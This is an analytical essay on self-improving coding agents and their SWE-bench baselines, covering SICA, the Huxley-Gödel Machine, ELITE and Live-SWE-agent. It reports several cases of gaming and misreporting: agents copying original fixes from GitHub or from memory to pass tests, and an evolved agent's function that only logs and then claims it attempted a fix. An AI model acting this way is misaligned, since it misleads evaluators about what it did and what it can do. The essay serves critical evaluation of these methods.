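Robeyns and colleagues also ran only one such search, which cost about $7,000. They noticed that early ideas strongly influenced later ones, so a search that began with a poor idea, such as fixating on caching open files, tended to keep producing variations on it. They therefore expect results to vary between searches, and their README lists reducing that variance as future work.

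### The missing comparison

The May 2025 version of the paper reports no score for any hand-designed coding agent, in either the main text or the appendices. The SWE-bench results compare SICA only with earlier versions of itself.

That is enough to support the paper's main claim, that an agent can edit its own code and do better on tests as a result. But Robeyns and colleagues also argue that self-editing "offers a sound alternative" to designing agents by hand through trial and error. To support this, they would have to show how well a hand-designed agent does under the same conditions.

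Published scores can't replace the missing comparison. Zhang and colleagues note that OpenHands scored 53.0% on the full test with the same Claude model, which matches SICA's best score. But OpenHands attempted 500 tasks and SICA 50, and a random 50 could easily be 7 points easier or harder than the full set. SICA also had a five-minute limit and could consult o3-mini. Under that limit, a hand-designed agent might score well below 50%, which would make SICA's 53% a real lead. It might also lose very little, in which case the $7,000 search only reached a level that was already available.

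Comparing SICA with a hand-designed agent would have been cheap. SICA's agents cost about $2 per problem on average, so a hand-designed agent with similar costs could have attempted the 50 tasks for around $100, or $500 if every task reached the $10 cap. Running SICA's last agent on the other 450 tasks without the time limit would have cost more, but it would have given readers a held-out score to compare with the leaderboard.

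*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, recommends comparing the updated agent with a frozen one on held-out tasks under matched conditions, and reporting costs and regressions as well as gains. SICA's table covers costs and regressions well. But if the frozen agent is the starting agent, a study can follow all of this advice and still report a large gain from a weak start, so the updated agent also needs to be compared with an outside agent.

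### AIME and GPQA: little gain from a strong model

Robeyns and colleagues ran a second search on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Both require reasoning but little or no work with files. The starting system averaged 76% across the two. The search added a geometry specialist, a symbolic calculator and several ways of checking answers, but the scores hardly improved.

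The paper does give an outside score for AIME and GPQA. At its high reasoning setting, o3-mini alone scored 87% on AIME and 79% on GPQA, a simple average of 83%. The starting system used o3-mini as its reasoning sub-agent and still did worse than o3-mini alone. The paper doesn't state whether the sub-agent also used the high setting, and a lower setting may account for part of the difference.

The SICA paper's explanation is that scaffolds can add little when the model already does well. In many runs, the main agent just passed the question to o3-mini. The paper also suggests that some of the added components may have interrupted the model's own chain of reasoning and made its answers worse. It argues that longer tasks, such as those in SWE-bench, leave more for a scaffold to do.

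This is a reasonable account of why the two searches went so differently, since the starting agent seems to have had much more room to improve on SWE-bench. Anthropic's 49% there suggests that the agent had roughly 30 points or more to gain with its main model, while o3-mini's scores on AIME and GPQA suggest about 7. The agent could perhaps have gained most of those 7 points by sending every question straight to o3-mini at the high setting and returning its answer. Instead, the search kept adding parts when removing some might have worked better. Robeyns and colleagues call this result saturation, which explains why a large gain was impossible but not why the search missed the small one.

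Question answering also differs from software repair in other ways, so a better test of the headroom explanation would be to run SICA's search on SWE-bench from a higher starting score. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025) includes such a run, using the Darwin Gödel Machine's starting agent and newer models, with GPT-5 for editing and GPT-5-mini for solving tasks. SICA's method raised the score from 40% to 50% on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks. This gain is much smaller than 36 points, which is consistent with the headroom explanation, but it amounts to only six tasks, or about one standard error. The search also began to fail repeatedly after 360 of its 800 planned task evaluations because its input had grown too long for the model, which may have lowered the final score.

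## The SWE-bench Verified leaderboard: how quickly a comparison agent goes out of date

Researchers who want an outside agent for comparison usually take one from the public SWE-bench leaderboard, where teams submit their agents' results. Entries drop in rank quickly. In October 2024, Anthropic's two-tool agent scored 49%, beating the previous best of 45%. Within two weeks, Neubig and Wang (2024) announced a score of 53% in *OpenHands CodeAct 2.1*. By 28 December, Anthropic's entry was ninth, according to *OpenHands CodeAct v2.1 v/s Tools + Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. In mid-2025, an agent from the software company Warp scored 71%, which was only enough for the top five.

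### Leading scores from 2024 to 2026

The table lists scores at or near the top when their developers or testers published them.

| Date | Score | Model | Scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 49.0% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | Anthropic's two-tool agent |
| October 2024 | 53.0% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | OpenHands CodeAct 2.1 |
| March 2025 | 65.4% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with o1 | Augment Code's agent |
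| May 2025 | 73.2% | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic's two-tool agent |
| August 2025 | 74.9% | GPT-5 | OpenAI's own |
| November 2025 | 77.4% | Gemini 3 Pro | Live-SWE-agent |
| November 2025 | 80.9% | Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic's own |
| September 2026 | 97.0% | Claude Opus 5 | mini-SWE-agent |

The first four rows are all based on one scaffold. OpenHands reused Anthropic's prompt and edit tool. Augment Code's *#1 open-source agent on SWE-Bench Verified by combining Claude 3.7 and O1* describes an agent whose developers also copied Anthropic's published design, extended it, and used o1 to combine candidate solutions. The 73.2% comes from *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design that treats it as the score of Anthropic's 2024 scaffold with a newer model.

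These scores were measured under different conditions. GPT-5's 74.9% covers only 477 of the 500 tasks, according to Epoch AI's SWE-bench page. If GPT-5 had failed the other 23, it would have scored about 71.4%.

The main self-improvement papers on this test appeared during the same period.

| System | Paper appeared | Outside agent used for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| SICA | April 2025 | None |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | May 2025 | OpenHands, the October 2024 entry |
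| Huxley-Gödel Machine | October 2025 | SWE-agent, from the leaderboard of the 300-task SWE-bench Lite |
| Live-SWE-agent | November 2025 | mini-SWE-agent with the same models, and leading commercial agents |

The Darwin Gödel Machine paper appeared in the month when Anthropic's scaffold reached 73.2%, 20 points above the OpenHands entry. That gap alone doesn't make the comparison unfair, because an entry can fall behind for different reasons.

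### Better models, better scaffolds and a worn-out test

Better models explain most of the rise up to 2025. Anthropic's scaffold gained 24 points in seven months when Claude Opus 4 replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An old entry overtaken this way is still a good measure of what people could do with the old model.

A better scaffold for the same model does make an entry outdated. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* lists scores for agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 33.6% for SWE-agent, an early open-source agent, to 53.6% for PatchPilot. OpenHands scored 53.0%, so despite its age, its entry was still a strong comparison for the model that Zhang and colleagues used.

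The third problem is that the test stops distinguishing good agents from better ones. Vals AI, a company that tests models, lists ten models between 92.0% and 97.0% on its SWE-bench page. Near the top, the standard error is about 0.8 points, and the first three models differ by only four tasks. At 97.0%, Claude Opus 5 failed 15 tasks. OpenAI's audit had found serious flaws in about 82 tasks, so the model must have passed at least 67 or so of those. Models may be able to work around some flaws, but OpenAI also found that they sometimes passed because they remembered details missing from the task description.

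Agents can also look up the answer. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, discarded their early runs because DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the original fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts. They then blocked all network access except to the model. On the 45 tasks that human reviewers had expected to take over an hour, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in mini-SWE-agent solved 22. Vals AI's percentages imply that the same model release and scaffold solved 40 of the same tasks. Vals AI doesn't state whether its agents could reach the internet, and different token limits or other settings may explain part of the gap. But a gap of 18 tasks is large enough to cast doubt on whether the 2026 scores measure only the ability to repair code.

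Even without internet access, the best models have little room left to improve on this test. In Liu and Han's runs, Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code solved about 93% of 492 tasks. A self-improvement study that started with such an agent could gain at most about 7 points. Researchers could now report a 30-point gain on this test only if they used an older or weaker model, or started with a scaffold that limits a strong model's performance.

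### Retirement without a settled replacement

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. Vals AI has since archived the test as saturated and no longer runs it on new models. Epoch AI still publishes results but labels the test "Flawed", and the SWE-bench team keeps its leaderboard online.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a set of 731 longer tasks in several programming languages, instead of SWE-bench Verified. It withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after an audit led it to estimate that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

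Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) released *SWE-Bench Pro V2* in October, after repairing 391 tasks and discarding 89, which left 642. For each repaired instruction, an engineer who had not seen the original task wrote a solution from the new text alone, and the repair counted only if that solution passed the hidden tests. They also blocked network access. One frontier model had copied fixes from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved, and it solved only 237 of those without access.

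The repaired test was nearly saturated when it was released. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of it, and the weakest of 11 systems solved 87.2%. Scores on a harder subset are more spread out, from 52.9% to 98.0%, but the subset has only 51 tasks, so a score near 50% has a standard error of 7 points. Researchers could use the subset to detect a large gain from a weaker model, but the best model has almost no room to improve on it.

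Other tests set different kinds of tasks. The SWE-bench team has released CodeClash, in which agents pursue goals instead of fixing a given issue, and ProgramBench, in which they write whole programs from scratch. OpenAI wants experienced developers to write new tests specifically for models. No single test has replaced SWE-bench Verified as the standard it was in 2024, and self-improvement results on the newer tests can't be compared directly with results on SWE-bench Verified.

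### mini-SWE-agent: one small scaffold for every model

The SWE-bench team compares models using mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold of about 100 lines of Python. The model gets the task description and a single tool, the bash shell. It writes a command, the program runs it and adds the output to the conversation, and this repeats until the model submits its solution. Each command runs in a new process, so only changes to files carry over between commands. The program never shortens the conversation, so an attempt ends if the conversation exceeds the model's context limit.

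The package description, *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0*, calls the program "perfect as a baseline system". According to the SWE-bench page on the setup, the team doesn't tune it for higher scores. It is therefore a modest standard that any agent adapted to the test ought to beat.

The scores below include models from the main self-improvement studies. *LIVE-SWE-AGENT* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists the earlier scores for four of the models as baselines, and *From Question Answering to Task Completion* gives those for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

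| Model in mini-SWE-agent | Earlier published score | Vals AI | Use in self-improvement studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | – | Darwin Gödel Machine, transfer test |
| GPT-5-mini | 59.8% | 60.8% | Huxley-Gödel Machine, Live-SWE-agent |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 69.0% | Huxley-Gödel Machine, Live-SWE-agent |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.6% | 70.0% | Live-SWE-agent |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 76.4% | Live-SWE-agent |
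| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 76.4% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 97.0% | – |

With GPT-5-mini, this small bash loop scores about 60%, 10 points more than SICA's search reached with the same model in its later rerun. The rerun used only 60 tasks, so the gap is uncertain, but a self-improved agent should at least match a program this simple.

GPT-5's two scores differ by 4 points even though the model and the scaffold have the same names. Chance could account for much of that difference. The scaffold has also changed. Version 1 reads commands from the model's text, while version 2 uses the model's built-in tool calling, and the SWE-bench team warns that the two may not be comparable. A paper that cites a mini-SWE-agent score should therefore give the version too.

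### Elaborate scaffolds with recent models

With recent models, elaborate scaffolds have mostly lost their advantage on SWE-bench Verified. Liu and Han ran seven models in mini-SWE-agent, Claude Code and OpenCode (an open-source coding agent), and repeated many of the runs unchanged. No scaffold led consistently. On the larger of their two task sets, with 445 scored tasks, Claude Code averaged 0.2 points higher than mini-SWE-agent across four models (90% interval −0.9 to +1.2). On the 45 hardest tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning one scaffold.

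In a smaller check, they removed the file-editing tools from Claude Code, and the number of the 45 hardest tasks that Claude Opus 5 solved changed by at most one. Newer models can apparently edit well enough through the shell, so the Darwin Gödel Machine's discovery of string replacement would probably add little today.

Scores still depend on the particular pairing of model and scaffold. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two, apparently because it doesn't let the model continue an answer that has hit the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hardest tasks, but the two were less than 2 points apart on the larger set.

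Vals AI found that two models scored higher with mini-SWE-agent than with their developers' own products. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% with mini-SWE-agent and 85.8% with Claude Code, and GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% with mini-SWE-agent and 76.4% with OpenAI's Codex. The products were cheaper and faster, however. Claude Code cost $0.67 and took about two minutes per task, compared with $1.92 and more than nine minutes for mini-SWE-agent, so some of the difference in scores may come from how long each agent keeps working.

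The evidence from other tests is mixed. In *CodeClash* (2025), replacing mini-SWE-agent with the better-equipped SWE-agent left the result unchanged in four of six cases and improved it slightly in two. But *Confucius Code Agent* (2025) reports a clear advantage for its own elaborate scaffold on SWE-bench Pro. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it solved 52.7% of tasks, compared with 43.6% for SWE-agent and 45.8% for Live-SWE-agent, which extends mini-SWE-agent. SWE-bench Pro has longer tasks, so the scaffold may matter more there. The scaffold's own developers reported these results, so an independent rerun would be useful.

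For a self-improvement study with a recent model, mini-SWE-agent is therefore a sensible minimum to beat, though other hand-designed agents may do better on long tasks.

### What "open source" and "checked" leave out

Zhang and colleagues considered only entries that were both open source and checked. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) counts 82 open-source entries on the Verified leaderboard, 61.6% of the total, and finds that closed entries have the higher median score. The open-source requirement therefore excludes more than a third of the entries, including many of the strongest agents. The "checked" requirement also excludes some open-source agents. Augment Code's open-source agent scored 65.4% and would have displaced OpenHands if the team had checked it by the April 2025 cut-off.

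The rule is still defensible, because a closed entry may not include enough information for a meaningful comparison. In December 2024, the two entries above OpenHands came from Amazon and a company called devlo. Amazon had not yet published how its agent worked, and devlo's submission gave no details. Without knowing the model or the number of attempts, researchers can't tell whether such an agent has a better scaffold. They also can't move a closed scaffold to another model or run it under their own time limit.

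A more serious problem is that the rule doesn't specify the model. OpenHands happened to use the same model as the search, but if the best checked entry had used a newer one, the comparison would have mixed the effects of model and scaffold. A better rule would fix the model first and then take the best scaffold that outsiders can run.

### An old score and a new one for the same scaffold

Suppose a team runs a self-improvement search with Claude Opus 4 and ends at 70.0% on all 500 tasks. The team could compare this with either of two scores for Anthropic's two-tool scaffold:

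- the 2024 score with Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 70.0 − 49.0 = +21.0 points
- the 2025 score with Claude Opus 4: 70.0 − 73.2 = −3.2 points

The second comparison is the fair one, because both agents use the same model. It shows that the search produced an agent that scores lower than a scaffold people had published before the search began. The 24.2-point difference between 49.0% and 73.2% comes from the newer model, which the team did not build. If the search had used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 49.0% would be the right baseline and 73.2% would be unfairly high.

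In the Darwin Gödel Machine's transfer test, the final agent scored 59.5% on 200 tasks with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 8.5 points above OpenHands on the same tasks. But OpenHands was using an older model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mini-SWE-agent, a bare shell loop, scored 52.8% on the full test, so the lead over it is 6.7 points, or about 1.6 standard errors. Augment Code's agent, the best open agent of the time, used the same model with help from o1 and scored 5.9 points higher than the self-improved agent. These gaps are rough because the task sets differ and both the self-improved agent and Augment Code's produce several candidate solutions. They suggest that the self-improved agent was probably better than mini-SWE-agent and probably worse than Augment Code's agent.

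### The case for a frozen comparison

Authors can't keep up with every new entry. A single search by Zhang and colleagues took two weeks, not counting the ablations and transfer tests. Switching to each newer model as it appeared would have meant repeating the search every time. Developers also retire old models, and then nobody outside the company can rerun the original experiment.

One advantage of a frozen entry is that its score and logs stay the same, so later readers can check which tasks it solved, as in the comparison of OpenHands with Anthropic's agent. Rerunning an agent introduces differences in software versions, token limits and network access, and the two GPT-5 scores in mini-SWE-agent show how much a result can change.

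These are good reasons to keep the old comparison, but not to leave out a current one. The SWE-bench team says a full mini-SWE-agent run with GPT-5-mini costs $18. At Vals AI's costs per task, a run with GPT-5 would cost about $135 and one with Claude Opus 5 about $645. Researchers who spend $22,000 on a search can afford to run a current agent shortly before publication, using the same model, tasks and network restrictions as the self-improved agent.

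## The Huxley-Gödel Machine: what "human-level" was measured against

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, developed by Wenyi Wang, Piotr Piękos and colleagues at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST), searches for better coding agents in much the same way as the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA. The team includes Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed the original Gödel machine. They made a more careful comparison with human design by giving a leading hand-designed agent the same language model as their own and running both on a second set of tasks. Their paper's subtitle calls the result "human-level coding agent development", where "human-level" refers to agents that people have designed, not to the skill of human programmers.

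### Choosing a parent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine favours parents with high scores. Wang and colleagues consider this short-sighted, because an agent can do well on the test and still produce poor descendants. They judge an agent by its clade, a biologist's term for an ancestor together with all its descendants:

clade score = tasks solved in the clade / tasks attempted in the clade

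Suppose agent A solved 20 of 50 tasks and its descendants solved 60 of 100, while agent B solved 25 of 50 and its descendants solved 30 of 100. B's own score is higher, 50% against 40%. But A's clade score is 53% and B's is 37%, so A is more likely to be the next parent.

The search repeats three steps until its budget runs out.

1. The program decides whether to create an agent or test one. It creates a new agent if the number of stored agents is no higher than N^0.6, where N is the number of task attempts so far. After 800 attempts this allows about 55 agents.
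2. To create an agent, the program draws a random number for each stored agent from a distribution centred near its clade score. The agent with the highest number edits a copy of its own code.
3. To test an agent, the program draws numbers in the same way from each agent's own results. The winner attempts one more task.

The distributions are wide for agents with few results, so these agents still have a chance of being picked. The distributions narrow as the budget shrinks, which makes the program more likely to pick agents that have already done well. The program hands out tasks one at a time, so it can stop testing a bad agent early.

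Wang and colleagues prove that a search with perfect knowledge of each clade's potential could imitate the original Gödel machine, under simplifying assumptions such as every edit using the same amount of resources. The real search has only the estimate above, so the proof doesn't guarantee good results. They checked the estimate by correlating it with the best score that an agent's descendants reached. On 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks the correlation was 0.78, compared with 0.44 for SICA's criterion and 0.28 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's. These figures give more weight to agents with more test results. Without the weights, the correlations are 0.51, 0.44 and 0.41, in the same order, a much smaller advantage.

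The later rerun of SICA with GPT-5-mini was part of a comparison in which all three searches began with the Darwin Gödel Machine's starting agent. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's final agent solved 34 of the 60 tasks, the Darwin Gödel Machine's solved 32, and SICA's solved 30. A two-task difference is too small to rank the first two searches, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine used less than half the computing time of the Darwin Gödel Machine.

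### A bash-only start on all 500 tasks

For the comparison with human design, Wang and colleagues removed the starting agent's file-editing tool and left only the bash tool, to build in as few assumptions as possible. They also raised the time limit from one hour to five. With GPT-5-mini, this starting agent solved 53.2% of all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks.

The agent with the editing tool had scored 40% on the smaller set. The tasks and time limits differ, so the tool may not explain the gap in scores, but removing the clumsy whole-file editor may well have helped.

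After 8,000 task attempts, the search returned an agent that solved 61.4% of the 500 tasks. The gain of 8.2 points, or 41 tasks, has a standard error of about 3 points if the errors are independent. This is good evidence of an improvement on these tasks, although the search used all of them to choose the agent.

Wang and colleagues note that 61.4% beats the best hand-designed GPT-5-mini agent on the leaderboard. That was presumably mini-SWE-agent, whose published score with this model was 59.8%. The lead is 1.6 points, or half a standard error. The search started from an agent with nearly the same bash-only design, but that agent scored 6.6 points lower than mini-SWE-agent. The reason for that gap is unclear, though the prompt or a limit on the length of the agent's exchange with the model may be part of it. Most of the improvement from the search only closed this gap.

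The paper doesn't list the edits behind the final agent, so readers can't check how many recreate existing designs. One example self-edit in the paper adds a function meant to fix errors automatically, but the function only records messages such as "Would attempt to install Python module" and then reports that it attempted a fix.

### The comparison with SWE-agent

Wang and colleagues next tested the evolved agent on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks. Ninety-three of these also belong to SWE-bench Verified, so they reported results on the other 207 separately as unseen tasks. They compared the agent with SWE-agent, which had the highest checked score on the Lite leaderboard on 22 September 2025. That entry used Claude 4 Sonnet. No checked entry used GPT-5-mini, so they ran SWE-agent with GPT-5-mini themselves.

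The task counts below follow from the percentages in the paper.

| Agent with GPT-5-mini | 207 unseen tasks | 93 tasks shared with Verified | All 300 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 72 (34.8%) | 60 | 132 (44.0%) |
| SWE-agent | 82 (39.6%) | 61 | 143 (47.6%) |
| Evolved agent | 83 (40.1%) | 64 | 147 (49.0%) |

The evolved agent leads by four tasks out of 300, three of them among tasks the search had already used and one among unseen tasks. The paper reports no standard errors, but the formula for independent scores gives a standard error of about 4.1 percentage points for the 1.4-point lead on all tasks and 4.8 for the 0.5-point lead on unseen tasks.

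Both agents attempted the same tasks, so the true standard errors are probably smaller. If the agents disagreed on a fifth of the tasks, as OpenHands and Anthropic's agent did on SWE-bench Verified, the standard errors would be about 2.6 and 3.1 points, still well above the leads.

This comparison has three strengths. Both agents use the same model, so a better model can't explain the result. Wang and colleagues ran SWE-agent themselves instead of copying a score from the leaderboard. They also included tasks that weren't used in the search, which SICA's and the Darwin Gödel Machine's developers didn't do for their main SWE-bench results.

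The tuning was less equal, because the search had 8,000 attempts to adapt its agent to GPT-5-mini, while SWE-agent kept the configuration its developers had submitted for Claude 4 Sonnet. A scaffold's score can drop a lot when the model changes, as happened to EPAM's agent with GPT-4o. Trying a few changes to SWE-agent's prompt and settings with GPT-5-mini might have been enough for it to solve four more tasks.

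SWE-agent was also not clearly the strongest scaffold available. It led the checked Lite entries with Claude 4 Sonnet, but it might not have led with GPT-5-mini. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an earlier SWE-agent had scored about 20 points below OpenHands and PatchPilot on SWE-bench Verified. SWE-agent may have caught up, but Wang and colleagues didn't run OpenHands or PatchPilot on Lite. They also didn't run mini-SWE-agent on Lite, though it had almost equalled their result on Verified. They considered only checked entries, which left out open agents such as Augment Code's.

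### Approaching, matching and surpassing

Published versions of the claim differ in strength. The abstract on the conference's page says the evolved agent "outperforms SWE-agent" when both use GPT-5-mini. The abstract in the conference proceedings is more cautiously worded and describes "human-level performance, matching the best officially checked results". The Decoder's *A self-rewriting AI from KAUST revives Jürgen Schmidhuber's vision* covered the work under the heading "Human-level performance on SWE-Bench Verified", although the paper makes its human-level claim about SWE-bench Lite.

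The proceedings wording is based on a different comparison from the one with GPT-5-mini. When Wang and colleagues ran the evolved agent with GPT-5, it solved 172 of the Lite tasks (57.3%), while SWE-agent's leaderboard entry with Claude 4 Sonnet had solved 170 (56.7%). Because the models differ, these scores don't show which scaffold is better. Running SWE-agent with GPT-5 would have settled this, but the paper gives no such score. The result does show that the evolved scaffold works with a second model.

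"Human-level" could mean that the agent approaches hand-designed agents, matches one of them or surpasses the best. The evidence for each is quite different.

The evolved agent clearly approaches hand-designed agents, in the sense that it scores within a few points of them. But the starting agent was already fairly close. On the unseen tasks, it scored 4.8 points below SWE-agent, or about one standard error. The search added 5.3 points on those tasks, also only about one standard error. There is clearer evidence that the search helped on the 500 tasks it trained on.

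To say that the evolved agent matches another agent, we need evidence that it is about as good and not much worse. SWE-agent with GPT-5-mini is the best candidate, since the two scores are nearly equal. But the range within two standard errors of the 1.4-point lead is about −7 to +10 points, or −4 to +7 if the agents disagreed on a fifth of the tasks. It is fair to say that the evolved agent "roughly matches an untuned SWE-agent" if readers allow for a difference of several points either way.

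To show that it surpasses the best hand-designed agent, an agent would need a clear lead over the strongest available scaffolds using the same model. Wang and colleagues ran one such scaffold, and their agent beat it by 1.4 points, which is less than the standard error. If the two agents' errors were independent, a test would need about 10,000 tasks for a lead of that size to reach two standard errors.

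The evolved agent also beat the leaderboard's previous best on the Lite version of SWE-bench-Live, a set of more recent tasks, scoring 27.0% with GPT-5.1 Codex mini against 24.7%. The model is less likely to have memorised the fixes for newer tasks. But the paper doesn't name the model behind the earlier score, so the 2.3-point lead may come from the model rather than the scaffold.

### Successors that compete with earlier searches

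Later studies have used the Huxley-Gödel Machine as a baseline. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps its method of choosing parents but changes the evidence given to the model for each edit. Earlier systems give the model one failed attempt at a time. The new system can also give it the same agent's attempts at two tasks, to reveal a recurring weakness, or two agents' attempts at the same task, so that the weaker agent can copy what worked.

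Ren and colleagues named their evaluation-free system ELITE. In each of ten rounds, a model reads the agent's code and proposes seven improvements, and the agent implements each one in a separate copy. The program checks only that the copies run properly. The agent then compares the working copies and combines compatible changes into one new version.

| System | Test and model | Starting agent | Start | Final | Hand-designed comparison agent |
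|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 500 Verified tasks, GPT-5-mini | Loop with a bash tool | 53.2% | 61.4% | Best GPT-5-mini entry on the leaderboard |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 207 unseen Lite tasks, GPT-5-mini | Loop with a bash tool | 34.8% | 40.1% | SWE-agent, 39.6% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | 60 Verified tasks, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Same one as for its rival | 68.3% | 78.3% | None |
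| Mendel Gödel Machine | Polyglot subset, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Same one as for its rival | 50.8% | 93.2% | None with the same model |
| ELITE | 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Bash tool and whole-file editor | 60.0% | 85.6% | None |
| ELITE | 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks, Qwen-3.7-Plus | Bash tool and whole-file editor | 33.3% | 45.6% | None |
| ELITE | 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 | mini-SWE-agent | 71.7% | 83.3% | The starting agent itself |

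Liu and colleagues compared the Mendel Gödel Machine with the Huxley-Gödel Machine, giving both searches the same starting agent, model and budget of 200 task attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, the Mendel Gödel Machine ended at 78.3% and the Huxley-Gödel Machine at 73.3%, a difference of three tasks. On Polyglot, the scores were 93.2% and 77.9%, a clear difference between the two final agents. The Mendel Gödel Machine's agent also solved 93.3% of the full Polyglot set, so its score didn't depend on the tasks used in the search. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they ran few independent searches, so the size of the advantage remains uncertain.

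For outside comparison, they chart other models' published Polyglot scores and write that their 93.3% surpasses GPT-5 with a far smaller model. The published scores come from a public leaderboard, where the scaffold and number of attempts may differ. A search that adapted its scaffold to Polyglot should have an advantage over a general-purpose setup. To show what the search adds to human design, they would have to run Aider or another hand-designed agent with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B under the same rules.

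Liu and colleagues' transfer test is a reason to suspect that such an agent would do well. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, their starting agent solved half of the 60 Verified tasks and the evolved agent solved two-thirds. Those tasks were not restricted to hard ones, yet in Liu and Han's runs, mini-SWE-agent with the same model solved about half of the 45 hardest tasks. Liu and colleagues ran DeepSeek without extended reasoning, which may explain some of the difference in performance.

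With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, ELITE averaged 85.6% over three runs of the search. Ren and colleagues' reruns of the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine averaged 86.7% and 88.3%. Those two searches had used the 60 tasks to guide their choices, while ELITE had no access to scores on them, so the near-tie counts in ELITE's favor. ELITE also cost about $8 per run, compared with $45 and $30 for the other two.

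The Huxley-Gödel Machine's agents gained 28 points on SWE-bench Pro, but little of that gain carried over to SWE-bench Verified. On 50 Verified tasks, they averaged 65.3%, compared with 64.0% for the starting agent and 73.3% for ELITE's agents. Five of ELITE's developers had also worked on the Huxley-Gödel Machine, so they had no obvious reason to run it badly. In a separate rerun by Liu and colleagues, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's Polyglot-trained agent scored 13.3% on SWE-bench Pro, below the starting agent's 16.7%. These results weaken the case that the search reliably finds improvements that carry over to other tests, although its original agent did somewhat better on SWE-bench Lite.

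ELITE's starting agent has the same kind of whole-file editor as the starting agents of 2025, and in one run its first improvements came easily. In the first successful round, six of the seven copies, each with a different change, scored between 76.7% and 83.3%, compared with 60.0% for their parent. The combined version reached 81.7%, and the remaining rounds added only 5 points.

Six different changes each raised the score by about 20 points, which is odd. Several of them may have repaired the same fault, or the 60.0% may have been low by chance. Whatever the reason, almost any reasonable edit could have produced most of the headline gain of about 26 points.

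Ren and colleagues also started one search from mini-SWE-agent with Claude Opus 5.5. That starting agent was itself designed by hand, so the gain of 11.7 percentage points measures improvement over human work. The gain comes from a single run and amounts to seven tasks out of 60, or about 1.5 standard errors.

However, the starting scores are surprisingly low. On the 50 Verified tasks, mini-SWE-agent scored 70.0% and the final agent 78.0%. Liu and Han had measured about 93% with the same model in Claude Code, and the scaffold made little difference in their runs. Harder tasks or tighter limits may explain the gap. If the limits caused it, the search may have produced an agent that works around them without having a better general design.

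### A better search can still end below a hand-designed agent

When two searches share a starting agent, a model and a budget, comparing them is a fair test of which search method finds more improvements from that start. The scores don't show how far the starting agent was below existing hand-designed agents, so both searches may produce agents that are still worse than those.

The original three-way comparison is a possible example. Even the winner, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, scored slightly lower on its 60 tasks (56.7%) than mini-SWE-agent did with the same model on the full test, although 60 tasks are too few to be sure that it was worse.

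Liu and colleagues' newer system beat the Huxley-Gödel Machine, but that doesn't show it would also beat SWE-agent. The Huxley-Gödel Machine agent that roughly matched SWE-agent came from a search with GPT-5-mini, a bash-only start and 8,000 task attempts. Liu and colleagues compared their system with a different agent, produced by a new run with another model and 200 attempts. Nobody has compared that agent with SWE-agent.

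Running mini-SWE-agent on the 60 tasks of the three-way comparison would have cost about $2 at the SWE-bench team's price. Wang and colleagues spent about $5,000 on their experiments.

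## Live-SWE-agent: self-modification from a simple but competitive start

Xia and colleagues at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign released Live-SWE-agent in November 2025. It starts from mini-SWE-agent, the small bash loop that performs about as well as much larger hand-designed agents, so any gain over its starting agent is also a gain over a good human design. Live-SWE-agent needs no search beforehand. It writes new tools for itself while it works on a task and discards them when the task ends.

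### How the agent writes its own tools

Xia and colleagues kept mini-SWE-agent's loop and its limits of 250 steps and $3 per task. They changed only the text the model receives, in two places.

The first change adds a passage to the initial prompt that explains how to write a tool as a Python script and run it from the shell, with an example of each. The passage also tells the model to create at least a simple tool for editing files. The tools don't have to be general, as long as they help with the task at hand.

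The second change adds a message after each command's output, with instructions to reflect on the previous steps and "decide if there are any tools you can create". If the output is longer than 10,000 characters, the model instead gets a warning to request less output.

On a sample of 50 tasks, the agent created about three tools per task, many of them for editing or searching files. One editing tool prints a warning if it can't find the text it should replace, whereas the shell command `sed` changes nothing and reports success. Other tools suit a single task, such as a script that displays library catalogue records in readable form.

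People wrote both changes to the prompt, which are the only lasting differences between the two agents. Test scores don't determine which tools are kept. The experiment therefore shows whether encouraging a model to write tools helps it, not whether a search can find a better agent.

### Scores beside mini-SWE-agent

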